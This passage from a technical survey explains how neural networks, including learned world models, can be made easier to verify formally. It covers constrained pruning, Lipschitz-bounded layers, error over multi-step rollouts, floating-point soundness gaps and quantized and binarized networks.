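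This result is encouraging for world models, but it isn't about proofs. The team took ℓ and u from recorded data. Other inputs could exceed these limits, so a proof would need certified ones. The error they report is the typical spread over 100 trials, whereas model error is the largest error over a region. Their controller also observes the objects again after every action and can correct for a bad prediction, but a fifty-step proof has to allow for all the errors in advance.

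Deleting weights is a less reliable way to make a network easier to verify than deleting ReLUs. Ordinary pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. In *VNN*, Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024) tested nine versions of a digit classifier with 10 to 90 percent of their weights pruned this way. The versions were still accurate but no easier to verify than the original.

Baninajjar and colleagues prune under constraints instead. They go through the network layer by layer and minimise the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which drives many of them to zero. For each of a set of validation images, every neuron must stay in its original state and the network must still choose the same class, by a set margin if the designer wants one. Because the states are fixed, each layer is an ordinary linear program. They then ran ERAN, a verifier based on linear relaxation, on 200 test images, allowing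 each pixel to change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Hidden layers | Verified before pruning | Verified after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 50 neurons | 22.5% | 75.5% |
| 5 of 100 neurons | 0.5% | 38% |
| 8 of 200 neurons | 0% | 3% |

The paper's headline figure of up to 76 times as many verified samples comes from the middle row, where the count rose from one image to 76. The gain over ordinary pruning on these digits was up to 46 times. Accuracy on the digits stayed in the same range. For networks that detect epileptic seizures, accuracy fell from 85.7 to 82.5 percent, but ordinary pruning to a similar number of weights reduced it to 68.4 percent.

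Part of the gain came from changing what the network computes. Baninajjar and colleagues used an exact verifier to run 1,800 checks on the smallest network, each testing whether some small change to a given image could make the network assign it to a given wrong class. In 269 cases this was possible for the original network and provably impossible for the pruned one. Becoming less sensitive to small input changes improves a classifier, but it could cause model error in a network that predicts forces, which has to respond to small changes in speed.

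### Keeping neurons in one state

Training can also discourage neurons from switching state near each training example. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for this to the usual training loss. For each example, the training procedure searches for the nearby input that changes the hidden layers' sums the most. It then adjusts the weights to make the sums for that input more like the sums for the original example. Counting the neurons that switch would give no gradient to train on, so the penalty uses the angle between the two sets of sums, with more emphasis on small layers.

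The table gives results for the largest of three digit classifiers, which has 1.9 million parameters. α,β-CROWN had a limit of 120 seconds per image, and the last three columns show the share of images it proved robust for three sizes of pixel change. TRADES and Madry are forms of adversarial training, and ReLU Stable is a 2019 method that pushes each neuron's computed upper and lower bounds to the same side of zero.

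| Training method | Accuracy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 99.1% | 94.5% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Madry | 99.3% | 87.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| ReLU Stable | 99.3% | 86.0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Consistency | 99.0% | 96.6% | 46.3% | 0% |
| ReLU Stable and consistency | 98.8% | 96.6% | 88.5% | 38.9% |

For changes of up to 0.1, verification took an average of 4 seconds per image after consistency training and between 9 and 21 seconds after the other three methods. Zongxin Liu and colleagues report speedups of up to 450 percent across all their tests. Accuracy fell by a fraction of a point here, but it can fall further. When they combined consistency with Madry's method on a network of 170,000 parameters, accuracy fell by 5.7 points, and the verified share also fell for changes of 0.1 and 0.2. Verification can also fail when many neurons are stable. For changes of 0.3, consistency training alone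 left 52.5 percent of the large network's neurons stable, but the verifier proved nothing in time.

A reachable set is usually much wider than these neighbourhoods of single images. In the car example, a neuron that stayed in one state from 0 to 30 metres per second would add no bend to the graph. If every neuron did this, N would be a straight line, and the best-fitting straight line misses the drag curve by up to 45 newtons, an eighth of the 360-newton difference between the curve's ends. Training can remove bends the curve doesn't need and move others away from common states, but the bends it does need have to stay, and a wide enough reachable set will cross them.

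### Weights of one sign

Interval bound propagation misses the cancellation between positive and negative weights. *T4V*, by Lin, Ivanov and colleagues, gives a small example. Two inputs each lie between −0.01 and 0.01. One neuron computes their sum, another computes three times their sum, and the output is five times the first neuron's value minus three times the second's. The output therefore equals −4 times the sum of the inputs and lies within ±0.08. Interval bound propagation works layer by layer and gives ±0.28.

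They prove that this loss disappears in linear layers if all the weights within each layer have the same sign. Adding ReLUs doesn't bring the loss back, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two values. For instance, the car's N has only positive weights, so interval bound propagation gives the same range as the exact method, 391 to 431 newtons, without branching.

But a network with only positive weights can never decrease as one of its inputs increases. Drag fits this restriction, but the sideways force of a tyre does not, because it grows with the angle between the wheel's heading and its direction of travel, then drops once the tyre starts to slide. Lin and colleagues therefore penalise negative weights during training rather than forbidding them. With this penalty, the share of digit images that a verifier could settle within a minute, by proof or counterexample, reached 90 percent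 for networks with two hidden layers. A network with five hidden layers lost more accuracy, and when the training loss also included interval bounds, its results varied widely between training runs once the penalty became too strong.

For exact solvers, Xu and colleagues recommend the opposite, balancing the signs. If the last hidden layer has 20 unstable neurons, ten with positive output weights and ten with negative, each end of the range needs ten integer variables for that layer, or at most 1,024 cases. If all 20 weights are positive, the lower end needs none, but the upper end needs 20, or about a million cases. The two recommendations conflict only for networks with mixed signs in other layers. If the weights within every layer share one sign, the intervals are already exact and the solver is unnecessary.

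### Lattice networks

A two-level lattice network, which Ferlez and Shoukry introduced in 2020, makes its linear pieces explicit. It computes several linear functions of the input, takes the minimum within each of several groups, and outputs the maximum of those minima. In this form, the two-neuron function f from the first section, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), is max(0, min(x + 1, 1)). Any continuous piecewise-linear function can be written this way.

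*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* proves that the time to verify a lattice network grows only polynomially with its number of neurons, if everything else stays fixed. The algorithm draws a boundary wherever two of the network's linear functions are equal. Within each region between these boundaries, the order of the functions' values doesn't change, so the network's output always equals the same linear function, and a linear program can check each region separately. The paper also proves a similar result for ordinary networks with one hidden layer, where each neuron adds one boundary.

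The number of inputs has to stay fixed because it is the exponent in the limit on the number of regions. A hundred boundaries divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable combinations of states for a hundred neurons. With six inputs, the limit is about 1.3 billion regions. This is consistent with verification being NP-complete in general, since the logic puzzles that make it hard need one input per variable.

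*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* also warns that some deep networks have a number of distinct linear pieces that grows exponentially with their number of neurons. A lattice network that computes the same function has to contain the linear function for every piece, so verification time that is polynomial in the number of linear functions can still be exponential in the number of neurons in the original network.

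### How many pieces a curve needs

Approximating x² with straight lines is an example of how the number of pieces needed depends on the accuracy required. If a line meets the curve at p and q, then halfway between them the line is at (p² + q²)/2 and the curve is at ((p + q)/2)². The gap there is (q − p)²/4, the largest on the piece. With n equal pieces on [0, 1], the largest error is therefore 1/(4n²), so keeping the error within 0.001 takes 16 pieces. Lowering every line by half the largest gap would halve the largest error, and 12 pieces would then be enough.

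A regular grid with 16 divisions per input has only 16 cells for one input, but 16⁶, or about 16.8 million, for six. Even with 12 divisions per input, six inputs give about 3 million cells. A network that had to fit an arbitrary smooth function separately in each cell would no longer be small.

Many functions have structure that avoids this. A sum of six squares needs only 15 bends per input, or 90 in total, and a product xy needs only two squares because it equals [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4. In a hybrid world model, explicit equations can supply this structure and leave each neural component with one or two inputs. The grid becomes a realistic estimate when many inputs interact in ways nobody can express as equations, as a tyre's load, temperature, wear and slip might.

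Depth produces pieces much more cheaply. Dmitry Yarotsky published a construction for x² in 2017 that starts from a single tooth:

T(x) = 2 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − ½)

On [0, 1], T rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying T to its own output gives two teeth, applying it again gives four, and so on. Write Tₛ for the result of applying T s times. Then

x − T₁(x)/4 − T₂(x)/16 − … − Tₘ(x)/4ᵐ

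is exactly the interpolation of x² with 2ᵐ equal pieces. Each extra layer doubles the number of pieces and divides the error by four. An error of one in a million needs 500 pieces, which means 499 bends in a network with one hidden layer. Yarotsky's network gets there with nine layers of two neurons each, plus a few neurons to carry the running total.

The true range of every Tₛ is [0, 1], but interval bound propagation gives these ranges for the first four:

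| Layer | Certified bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | [−2, 2] |
| 2 | [−6, 4] |
| 3 | [−14, 8] |
| 4 | [−30, 16] |

After four layers the bound is 46 times as wide as the true range. Linear relaxation can recover [0, 1] at every layer if the slope of the lower line, α, is well chosen. With α = ½ the bounds are exact, while with α = 0 they are [0, 2] after one layer and [−2, 4] after two. In a larger network one set of slopes rarely suits every input, so the verifier has to branch. Depth lets a small network represent many linear pieces, but an exact verifier may still have to examine all 512 of them in the nine-layer network, as it would in the wide one.

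## Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

If no layer of a network can increase the distance between two inputs, the whole network can't either. Such a network is called 1-Lipschitz because its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The designer knows this bound before training begins, and a verifier can use it without branching or running a solver.

Most other networks also have a finite Lipschitz constant (attention layers are an exception), but the product of their layers' norms usually overstates it. The norm of a weight matrix W, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the product overstates the constant partly because it has to hold for every activation function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it doesn't use the fact that a ReLU's slope is never negative.

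Badings and colleagues use that fact, with a method from Combettes and Pesquet. ReLU(z) is the average of z and |z|, so a network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and a ReLU layer between them has a Lipschitz constant of at most (‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖)/2. Suppose W₁ doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, while W₂ does the opposite. The product of the two norms is 4, the improved bound is 2.5 and the true constant is 1. Semidefinite programs, which are optimisation problems over matrices, can give tighter bounds but scale badly. Ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, build such a program into training and find that the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

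### Layers that cannot stretch

In a ReLU layer, only the weight matrix W can stretch distances, because the added constants shift all points equally. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that control W in three places: the training loss, the network's formula and the optimiser. Many of these methods make W orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects its input without changing any length. In symbols, WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped and I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged.

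In 2017, Cisse and colleagues encouraged orthogonality by adding a penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I. With the right step size, one gradient step on this penalty replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). If W is a single number w, the step gives w(3 − w²)/2, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. In a real network, the prediction loss keeps moving W away from orthogonality, and there is time for only a few corrections after each update. W therefore ends up only close to orthogonal, so the designer still has to compute its norm to get a valid Lipschitz constant.

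Penalising the stretch between sampled pairs of inputs gives an even weaker guarantee. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) compares each training point with random neighbours. The stretch measured on those pairs is only a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, because the network may stretch some untested pair more.

The designer can instead write a formula that turns any free parameters into an admissible W. One such formula is the Cayley transform. Take any square matrix θ, let A = θ − θᵀ, and set

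W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

For any vector y, (I − A)y and (I + A)y have the same length, because their squared lengths differ only in the sign of the term 2yᵀAy, which is zero when A is skew-symmetric. The matrix W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ maps the second vector to the first, so it preserves length. In two dimensions, A has a single free parameter a, with a in the top right corner, −a in the bottom left and zeros on the diagonal. With a = 0.5, the rows of W are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by about 53 degrees. Changing a changes only the angle of rotation, so gradient descent can adjust a freely and W will still preserve length.

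A residual layer adds a correction to its own input. Ordinarily this is risky, because the layer's constant can be as high as 1 plus that of the correction. The SLL layer, which Araujo and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the problem with this formula:

f(x) = x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b)

Here D is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the sums of the absolute values in each row of θᵀθ. Dividing by D keeps the correction small enough that it can reverse the difference between two inputs but never lengthen it. With a single input, θ = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. Its slope is 1 for negative x and −1 for positive x.

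An optimiser can also keep W orthogonal. It starts from an orthogonal matrix, discards the part of the gradient that points out of the set of orthogonal matrices, and moves along that set instead of in a straight line. In the two-dimensional example, each update would change the rotation angle slightly. Brau and colleagues know of no such update that acts directly on the kernels of convolutional layers. This limitation matters for networks that process images, but not for one that maps a few measurements to a force.

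The software has to evaluate and differentiate the formulas at every training step, which adds computation. For dense layers, it can store the finished W after training, so prediction takes no more computation than with an ordinary layer. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies such layers to a network that labels every pixel of an image. In that network, the added training time is limited and the product of the layers' constants becomes a meaningful certificate.

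### From a constant to an output bound

A network that models a force changing by up to 25 newtons for each metre per second needs a Lipschitz constant of 25, not 1. Multiplying either the input or the output of a 1-Lipschitz network by L gives an L-Lipschitz network. *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits the factor for several architectures in its comparisons, multiplying the input and the output by √L each.

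As in the first section, one evaluation at a centre c then certifies that every input within distance r of c gives an output within L·r of the network's output at c. L needs no separate proof because it follows from the network's construction.

Inputs in different units need separate scaling factors. Suppose a tyre's sideways force changes by up to 80,000 newtons per radian of slip angle, but by at most 1 newton per newton of load. With a single constant of 80,000 for both inputs, an uncertainty of 100 newtons in the load would give a useless range of plus or minus 8 million newtons. The designer can instead compute g(80,000 · angle, load), where the network g has a Lipschitz bound of 1. If the angle is uncertain by 0.001 radians and the load by 100 newtons, the output is then within √(80² + 100²), or about 128 newtons, of its central value.

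Even a tight Lipschitz constant can give a loose output bound, because it is set by the function's steepest slope over the whole input range. The drag curve 160 + 0.4v² needs a constant of at least 24 to cover speeds up to 30 metres per second. Between 9 and 11 metres per second, the true force varies by only 16 newtons, but a constant of 25 gives a range of 50 newtons. A verifier can also run interval bound propagation or linear relaxation on the same network, then keep the tighter lower bound and the tighter upper bound.

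In classification, the equivalent calculation gives the largest input change that provably can't alter the answer. For Euclidean distance, this is the winning class's lead over the runner-up, divided by L√2. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on a small photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56 gives the winning class a lead of 10.2, which disappears within a distance of about 0.07, while a 1-Lipschitz network provably keeps its answer up to a distance of about 0.24. Because the guaranteed distance depends on the lead, a classifier also needs a loss that rewards large leads. A network that predicts forces can be trained without such a loss, since the width L·r can be used directly to compute a reachable set.

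### Training the product to be tight

Kuang and colleagues keep the easily computed product of norms and train the network so that the product comes close to the true constant. They attribute the gap between the two to three causes. First, the product is calculated as if every neuron were active, even when some are not. For example, ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)) is zero for every x, but its product is one million. Second, the constants added in each layer can make neurons cancel each other, which the norms don't reflect. Third, one layer can reverse another's scaling. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and its added constant by a thousand and dividing its outgoing weights by a thousand leaves the function unchanged, but can greatly increase the product.

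To fix this, they add the product itself to the training loss. They prove that this removes the waste in a simplified case, where several square matrices must multiply to the identity. The product of the matrices' norms is then smallest exactly when each matrix stretches all directions equally. They also replace each ReLU with a pair of outputs, cos z and sin z. One is steep wherever the other is flat, so their gradients are never both zero, and the next layer's weights can absorb the added constants.

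To measure the remaining looseness, they search for two inputs that the network stretches as much as possible. The steepest pair gives a lower limit on the true constant, and the product gives an upper limit:

| Task | Penalty | Lower limit | Upper limit | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | no | 105.7 | 179.2 | 6.7% |
| Iris flowers | yes | 5.84 | 5.84 | 3.3% |
| Handwritten digits | no | 59.0 | 187.3 | 1.70% |
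| Handwritten digits | yes | 5.18 | 5.69 | 1.41% |

On the digits, the provable constant is thus within 10 percent of the true one. The penalty also reduced the true constant at least tenfold without raising the test error.

These classifiers are small, and the exact methods of the previous section don't apply to them because their sine and cosine outputs have no straight pieces. Kuang and colleagues also tried other activation functions. The absolute value often gave the tightest bounds and the best fit, while ReLU gave the loosest bounds and the worst fit. The absolute value has two straight pieces, so a designer could combine a built-in Lipschitz bound with the restriction to straight pieces.

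A penalty doesn't guarantee that a network will meet a chosen Lipschitz constant, whereas layers such as SLL meet it by construction. In a separate comparison with ten target values, one network trained with a penalty finished with a product of 77.60 against a target of 77.43, though 77.60 is still a valid bound for that network.

### Lipschitz models over many steps

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, study what a Lipschitz limit does to a model that an agent runs repeatedly in order to plan. Suppose the model's one-step prediction is off by at most Δ in every state and for every action. They prove that after n steps the error is at most

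Δ · (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

where K is either the model's Lipschitz constant or the environment's, whichever is smaller. This is the geometric series from the rollout bound, except that a calm environment can now make up for an erratic model. If the environment never stretches distances, the error grows at most in proportion to n, even if the model's own constant is 1.2. A verifier can rely on this only if somebody has established the environment's constant. The theorem also limits only model error, and any looseness in the verifier's bounds still grows with the constant it can prove for the model.

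The bound can't be improved in general. If the real next state is K·s and the model predicts K·s + Δ, the error equals the bound after any number of steps.

The theorem also covers random environments, provided that they work by choosing at random among deterministic maps that share a Lipschitz bound. The error is then the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the environment adds or subtracts 1 at random and the model adds or subtracts 1.1. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of difference between distributions, is infinite because the two distributions have no outcomes in common.

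Asadi and colleagues then trained models of two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, from 15,000 and 10,000 recorded transitions. They controlled the Lipschitz constant by capping the size of the weights. For each cap, they trained 20 models and kept the one with the median validation error. They then trained a policy entirely inside that model and tested it in the actual task. On both tasks, an intermediate cap gave the best policy. When they trained networks to recover five functions from 30 points, the error was also lowest at an intermediate constant. These results suggest that limiting the Lipschitz constant helps with planning on small problems, but the team measured only rewards and fit and did not certify any of the networks.

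A model with a Lipschitz constant below 1 is contracting, so uncertainty about the starting state shrinks at every step. With a constant of 0.95, less than 8 percent of the initial uncertainty remains after 50 steps.

Whether a model contracts depends on how the designer measures distance. For example, each step of a linear model might replace the first variable with half its value plus the second variable, and halve the second variable. In ordinary units, one step can stretch the difference between two states by a factor of 1.21. If a difference in the second variable counts four times as much, the factor is 0.64. Converting back to ordinary units can multiply the bound by up to 4, but this happens only once, so the bound still shrinks over a long run.

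Recurrent equilibrium networks, which Revay, Wang and Manchester published in 2024, find a suitable measure of distance during training. Each has an internal state x, an input u and a set of neurons w:

- next x = A·x + B₁·w + B₂·u + b
- w = σ(C·x + D·w + E·u + c)

The capital letters are weight matrices, b and c are constants, and σ is the activation function. Since w appears on both sides of the second equation, the software has to solve for it at every step. Formulas similar to the Cayley transform produce the matrices from free parameters, so the model is contracting throughout training. In 2025 Barbara, Wang and Manchester replaced the second equation with an ordinary 1-Lipschitz network connected in a loop to a linear system, which avoids solving for w.

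Brau and colleagues describe a hybrid model that needs contraction to run. Massi and colleagues simulate analogue audio circuits with explicit circuit equations and use neural networks for the nonlinear parts. At each moment, their software finds the circuit's signals by repeating a calculation until it settles. The calculation is sure to settle only if the combined map is contracting, and building the Lipschitz limit into the networks guarantees that it is.

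### What the limit costs

Suppose the real system moves the states −r and r to points 2Gr apart, stretching the distance between them by a factor of G. An L-Lipschitz model can place its two predictions at most 2Lr apart. If L is below G, the two prediction errors add up to at least 2(G − L)r, so one of them is at least (G − L)r. With G = 1.5, L = 1 and r = 1, the larger error is at least 0.5, and more data or neurons can't bring it below that.

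Over many steps, this error can cancel the benefit of the tight bound. Suppose the real state is multiplied by 1.5 at each step and the model leaves it unchanged, which is the best a 1-Lipschitz model can do over an interval centred on zero. If the state starts between 0.9 and 1.1, the model's reachable set stays in that range forever. The real state leaves the range after one step, and a real state that starts at 1 reaches 57.7 after ten steps. A sound guarantee would have to add the model error to the enclosure at every step. That error is half the state's distance from zero, so it grows as the enclosure widens, which brings back the growth that the restriction removed from the model.

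The error caused by the limit therefore depends on how steep the missing function is. For the car's drag curve, a limit of 24 causes no error at speeds up to 30 metres per second. A limit of 20 causes an error of at least 5 newtons somewhere between 25 and 30 metres per second. With a limit of 10, the largest error is at least 61 newtons.

A hybrid model can avoid much of this by using an explicit equation for the steep part. If the code already contains a drag term of 0.35v², the network only has to supply 160 + 0.05v², and a Lipschitz constant of 3 is enough. The whole model is as steep as before, but the verifier can bound the steep term directly from its formula.

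Contraction suits the car's speed better than its position. Two cars that start 100 metres apart and drive identically stay 100 metres apart. A model that shrank this gap by 5 percent in one step would misplace at least one car by 2.5 metres or more. Contraction suits an upright pole on a cart even less, because small tilts grow.

A network with a Lipschitz bound cannot represent an abrupt event exactly. Suppose a car rolls towards a wall at 2 metres per second, and the model predicts its velocity a tenth of a second later. If the gap is slightly more than 20 centimetres, the car is still moving at 2 metres per second after the step. If the gap is slightly less, the car hits the wall and bounces back at 0.4 metres per second. The two velocities differ by 2.4 metres per second because they have opposite directions, so any continuous model is wrong by about 1.2 metres per second or more somewhere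 near the 20-centimetre boundary. A smaller Lipschitz bound spreads the error over a longer stretch of road. If the predicted velocity can change by at most 1 metre per second for each metre of position, it takes at least 2.4 metres to change from one outcome to the other.

Walls have a similar effect in Asadi and colleagues' example of a grid world, where an agent moves one cell at a time. If two neighbouring agents both try to move up, an obstacle may stop only one of them, which can double the distance between them. The environment's Lipschitz constant is therefore 2.

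In a hybrid world model, the designer can write contact with a wall as an if-statement and use a separate smooth network for each case. When the enclosure reaches the wall, the verifier follows both cases. The reachable set still splits because the real outcomes differ that much. But the code has to locate the boundary, which is easy for a wall on a map and hard for a patch of ice. If a network also has to learn the boundary from data, a low Lipschitz limit will blur it.

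### Which functions the layers can represent

A 1-Lipschitz network may also fail to fit a function that is itself 1-Lipschitz, such as |x|. The usual ReLU network for |x| computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and its two weight matrices each have a norm of √2. Dividing each matrix by √2 to bring its norm down to 1 reduces the output to |x|/2.

No choice of weights lets the network compute |x| if every matrix must have a norm of at most 1. For the output to have a slope of 1 or −1, no layer can reduce the signal's length, so every neuron that carries part of the signal must be on, both below and above zero. But if the same neurons are on throughout, the network computes a straight line rather than |x|.

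Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed a different activation function, GroupSort, in 2019. It divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group from largest to smallest, which doesn't change the length of the layer's vector. To compute |x|, the first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, sorting puts |x|/√2 first and −|x|/√2 second, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2. Both weight matrices now have a norm of exactly 1. Sorting a pair only takes a maximum and a minimum, so these networks are still piecewise-linear and a mixed-integer solver can handle them exactly.

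Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function as closely as desired without exceeding the function's Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues point out that the proof measures distance by the largest change in any one variable and doesn't carry over directly to Euclidean distance. ReLU networks can also approximate these functions if they have residual layers. A single neuron in an SLL network can compute −|x|, and in 2025 Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved that 1-Lipschitz residual ReLU networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded region.

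Both results are for networks with a single output, and Brau and colleagues know of no such result for general vector outputs. The results therefore cover a network that supplies one force but not one that predicts a whole next state. The designer could use a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each state variable, but in Euclidean distance two of them together can have a constant of √2, which allows growth by a factor of about 34 million over 50 steps. If distance means the largest change in any one variable, the combined constant stays at 1, but the undamped springs from the earlier example then have a constant of 1.095, so a 1-Lipschitz model can't represent them exactly. The theorems also don't limit how large the network must be.

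### Errors in the certified constant

All these guarantees depend on the computed norms, which power iteration, the usual method, underestimates. It repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by WᵀW, which turns the vector towards the direction that W stretches most, and then measures how much W stretches the result. If W doubles one coordinate and leaves the other alone, starting from a vector with two equal coordinates gives successive estimates of 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997, which approach the true norm of 2 from below.

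If a designer stops at the second estimate and divides W by it, the resulting Lipschitz constant is 1.023, not the expected 1. With an error of 0.01 per step, the deviation after 50 steps could reach 0.92, but the designer would calculate a bound of 0.50. An enclosure based on that bound could miss states that the system reaches.

Such faults have occurred in published software. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier for Lipschitz-bounded classifiers in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and proved it correct. In the process, they found exploitable errors in the reference implementation of GloRo, an earlier method for training and certifying such classifiers. In one demonstration, the GloRo implementation certified a digit classifier as robust to changes of up to 1.58 on 98.42 percent of test images, but an attack found changes within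 that limit that altered the classification of an even larger share.

A designer can avoid underestimates by using an upper bound on the norm. Asadi and colleagues used the square root of the sum of all squared weights, which is never too low but gives 10 instead of 1 for an orthogonal matrix with 100 rows. Gram iteration starts from that bound and tightens it by repeatedly squaring the matrix, which gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001 in the example above. Every step gives a valid bound, provided the software rounds upwards.

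## Quantized and binary networks

Developers use quantized networks, which compute with small integers, mostly to save time and energy. Tesla, for example, designed the third version of its Autopilot computer for 8-bit networks (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020, *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*). Quantization also changes what a verifier can prove, partly for the better and partly for the worse.

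### One neuron in whole numbers

In a quantized network, every integer stands for a multiple of a fixed step. If the integers from 0 to 255 represent speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second, one step is about 0.118 metres per second, and the integer 204 means 24 metres per second. Henzinger and colleagues describe what a neuron does with such integers:

- Sum: it multiplies the inputs by integer weights and adds an integer constant.
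- Scale and round: it divides the sum by a power of two and rounds down.
- Clip: it replaces a negative result with 0, and a result above the largest allowed value with that value.

Take a neuron with weights 5 and −3, a constant of 4, a divisor of 4 and outputs from 0 to 15, which fit in four bits:

| Inputs | Sum | Divided by 4 | Rounded down | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 2 | 33 | 8.25 | 8 | 8 |
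| 15 and 0 | 79 | 19.75 | 19 | 15 |
| 1 and 6 | −9 | −2.25 | −3 | 0 |

Clipping at 0 is the same as applying a ReLU. Between the two clipping points, the output rises in steps, whereas a ReLU's output rises in a straight line.

Interval bound propagation works almost unchanged on this neuron, because rounding and clipping never reverse the order of two values. If the first input lies between 6 and 8 and the second between 1 and 3, the sum lies between 25 and 41 and the output between 6 and 10.

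Clipping also stops intervals from growing without limit. For example, clipping the output of every layer of the tooth network for x² to its true range, [0, 1], would leave the function unchanged and make its interval bounds exact. A designer can clip an unquantized network too, so this isn't really a reason to use whole numbers.

### Proofs about the program that runs

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a fixed number of digits, so the order of operations can affect the result. With three significant digits, computing 100 + 0.4 − 100 from left to right gives 0, because 100.4 rounds to 100. Subtracting 100 from 100 first and then adding 0.4 gives 0.4.

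Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this gap can make a verifier's answer wrong. They trained two small image classifiers and certified them with MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They ran each classifier on 32 images with five implementations of convolution from the software library PyTorch, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of these, they found a permitted change to the image that made the running network classify it differently, although MIPVerify had ruled this out. The fastest but least precise implementation accounted for 32 of the 82.

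Jia and Rinard chose images that MIPVerify could only just certify, so their results don't imply that a quarter of ordinary certificates are wrong. CROWN, whose bounds are looser, certified none of the borderline digit images. But Jia and Rinard also built networks that CROWN certified wrongly, so looser bounds don't reliably protect against rounding errors.

More recent work suggests that the problem affects verifiers generally. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) tested eight verifiers on networks designed to behave differently in different numerical environments, and every verifier missed harmful behaviour in at least some of the networks. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds do cover the running network's output if the verifier uses the same precision and adds numbers in the same order as the deployed program. That order can depend on the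 hardware, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes at once.

Other researchers are working on proofs that account for floating-point execution. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) includes 96 test problems built from logic puzzles, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses certificates based on Lipschitz constants.

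Quantization avoids the problem because integer addition gives the same result in any order, unless a number outgrows its register. According to Henzinger and colleagues, adding n products of k-bit integers safely takes 2k + log₂(n) + 1 bits. An 8-bit neuron with 784 inputs therefore needs 27 bits, and registers usually have 32. The verifier can work with exactly the integers the chip computes. But it must analyse the network after quantization, since Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner found in 2020 that a property can hold before quantization and fail afterwards.

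This advantage matters more for a controller than for a world model. Near 400 newtons, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00003 newtons apart, while the tailwind in the car example changed the force by 150 newtons. Unless the network greatly amplifies its rounding errors, a tiny addition to the model error accounts for them. The world model doesn't have to run in the car, because the proof can treat it as a mathematical function. Rounding errors become a serious problem if a controller plans by running the model, or if the network comes from somebody the developers don't trust.

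### Networks as Boolean formulas

A binary, or binarized, network takes quantization to its limit. Its weights are −1 or 1, with 0 for connections that training has removed, and each hidden neuron outputs 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 exactly when

x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1

where each input is also 0 or 1. Since −x₃ equals (1 − x₃) − 1, the condition is the same as x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃) ≥ 2. In words, at least two of the statements "x₁ is on", "x₂ is on" and "x₃ is off" must be true. Every binary neuron counts true statements and compares the count with a threshold in this way, so the whole network becomes a Boolean formula. A SAT solver, which is a program for satisfiability problems, can then search for an input that breaks the property. If none exists, the property holds.

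Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, adapted a SAT solver to handle these counts directly. The solver keeps a running count for each neuron and fixes the neuron's output as soon as the known inputs determine it. This made verification more than a hundred times faster than with the unmodified solver.

Changes to training helped even more. An earlier method for removing weights kept most of those in the first layer. When Jia and Rinard removed weights more evenly across layers, the average solving time for a small digit classifier fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, and accuracy hardly changed. For a larger network they also penalised high thresholds, because a solver can more easily determine the output of a neuron with a low threshold. On CIFAR-10 this cut the average solving time from 206 seconds to 0.009 seconds, but accuracy fell from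 53.9 to 35.2 percent.

They compared their binary networks with ReLU networks that had the same layers and that Xiao and colleagues had trained to be easy to verify. The table gives the results for the smaller design, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Times are averages per image and include setting up the problem.

| Images and largest pixel change | Accuracy, binary | Accuracy, ReLU | Certified, binary | Certified, ReLU | Time, binary | Time, ReLU |
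|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 97.4% | 98.7% | 89.3% | 94.3% | 0.016 s | 5.5 s |
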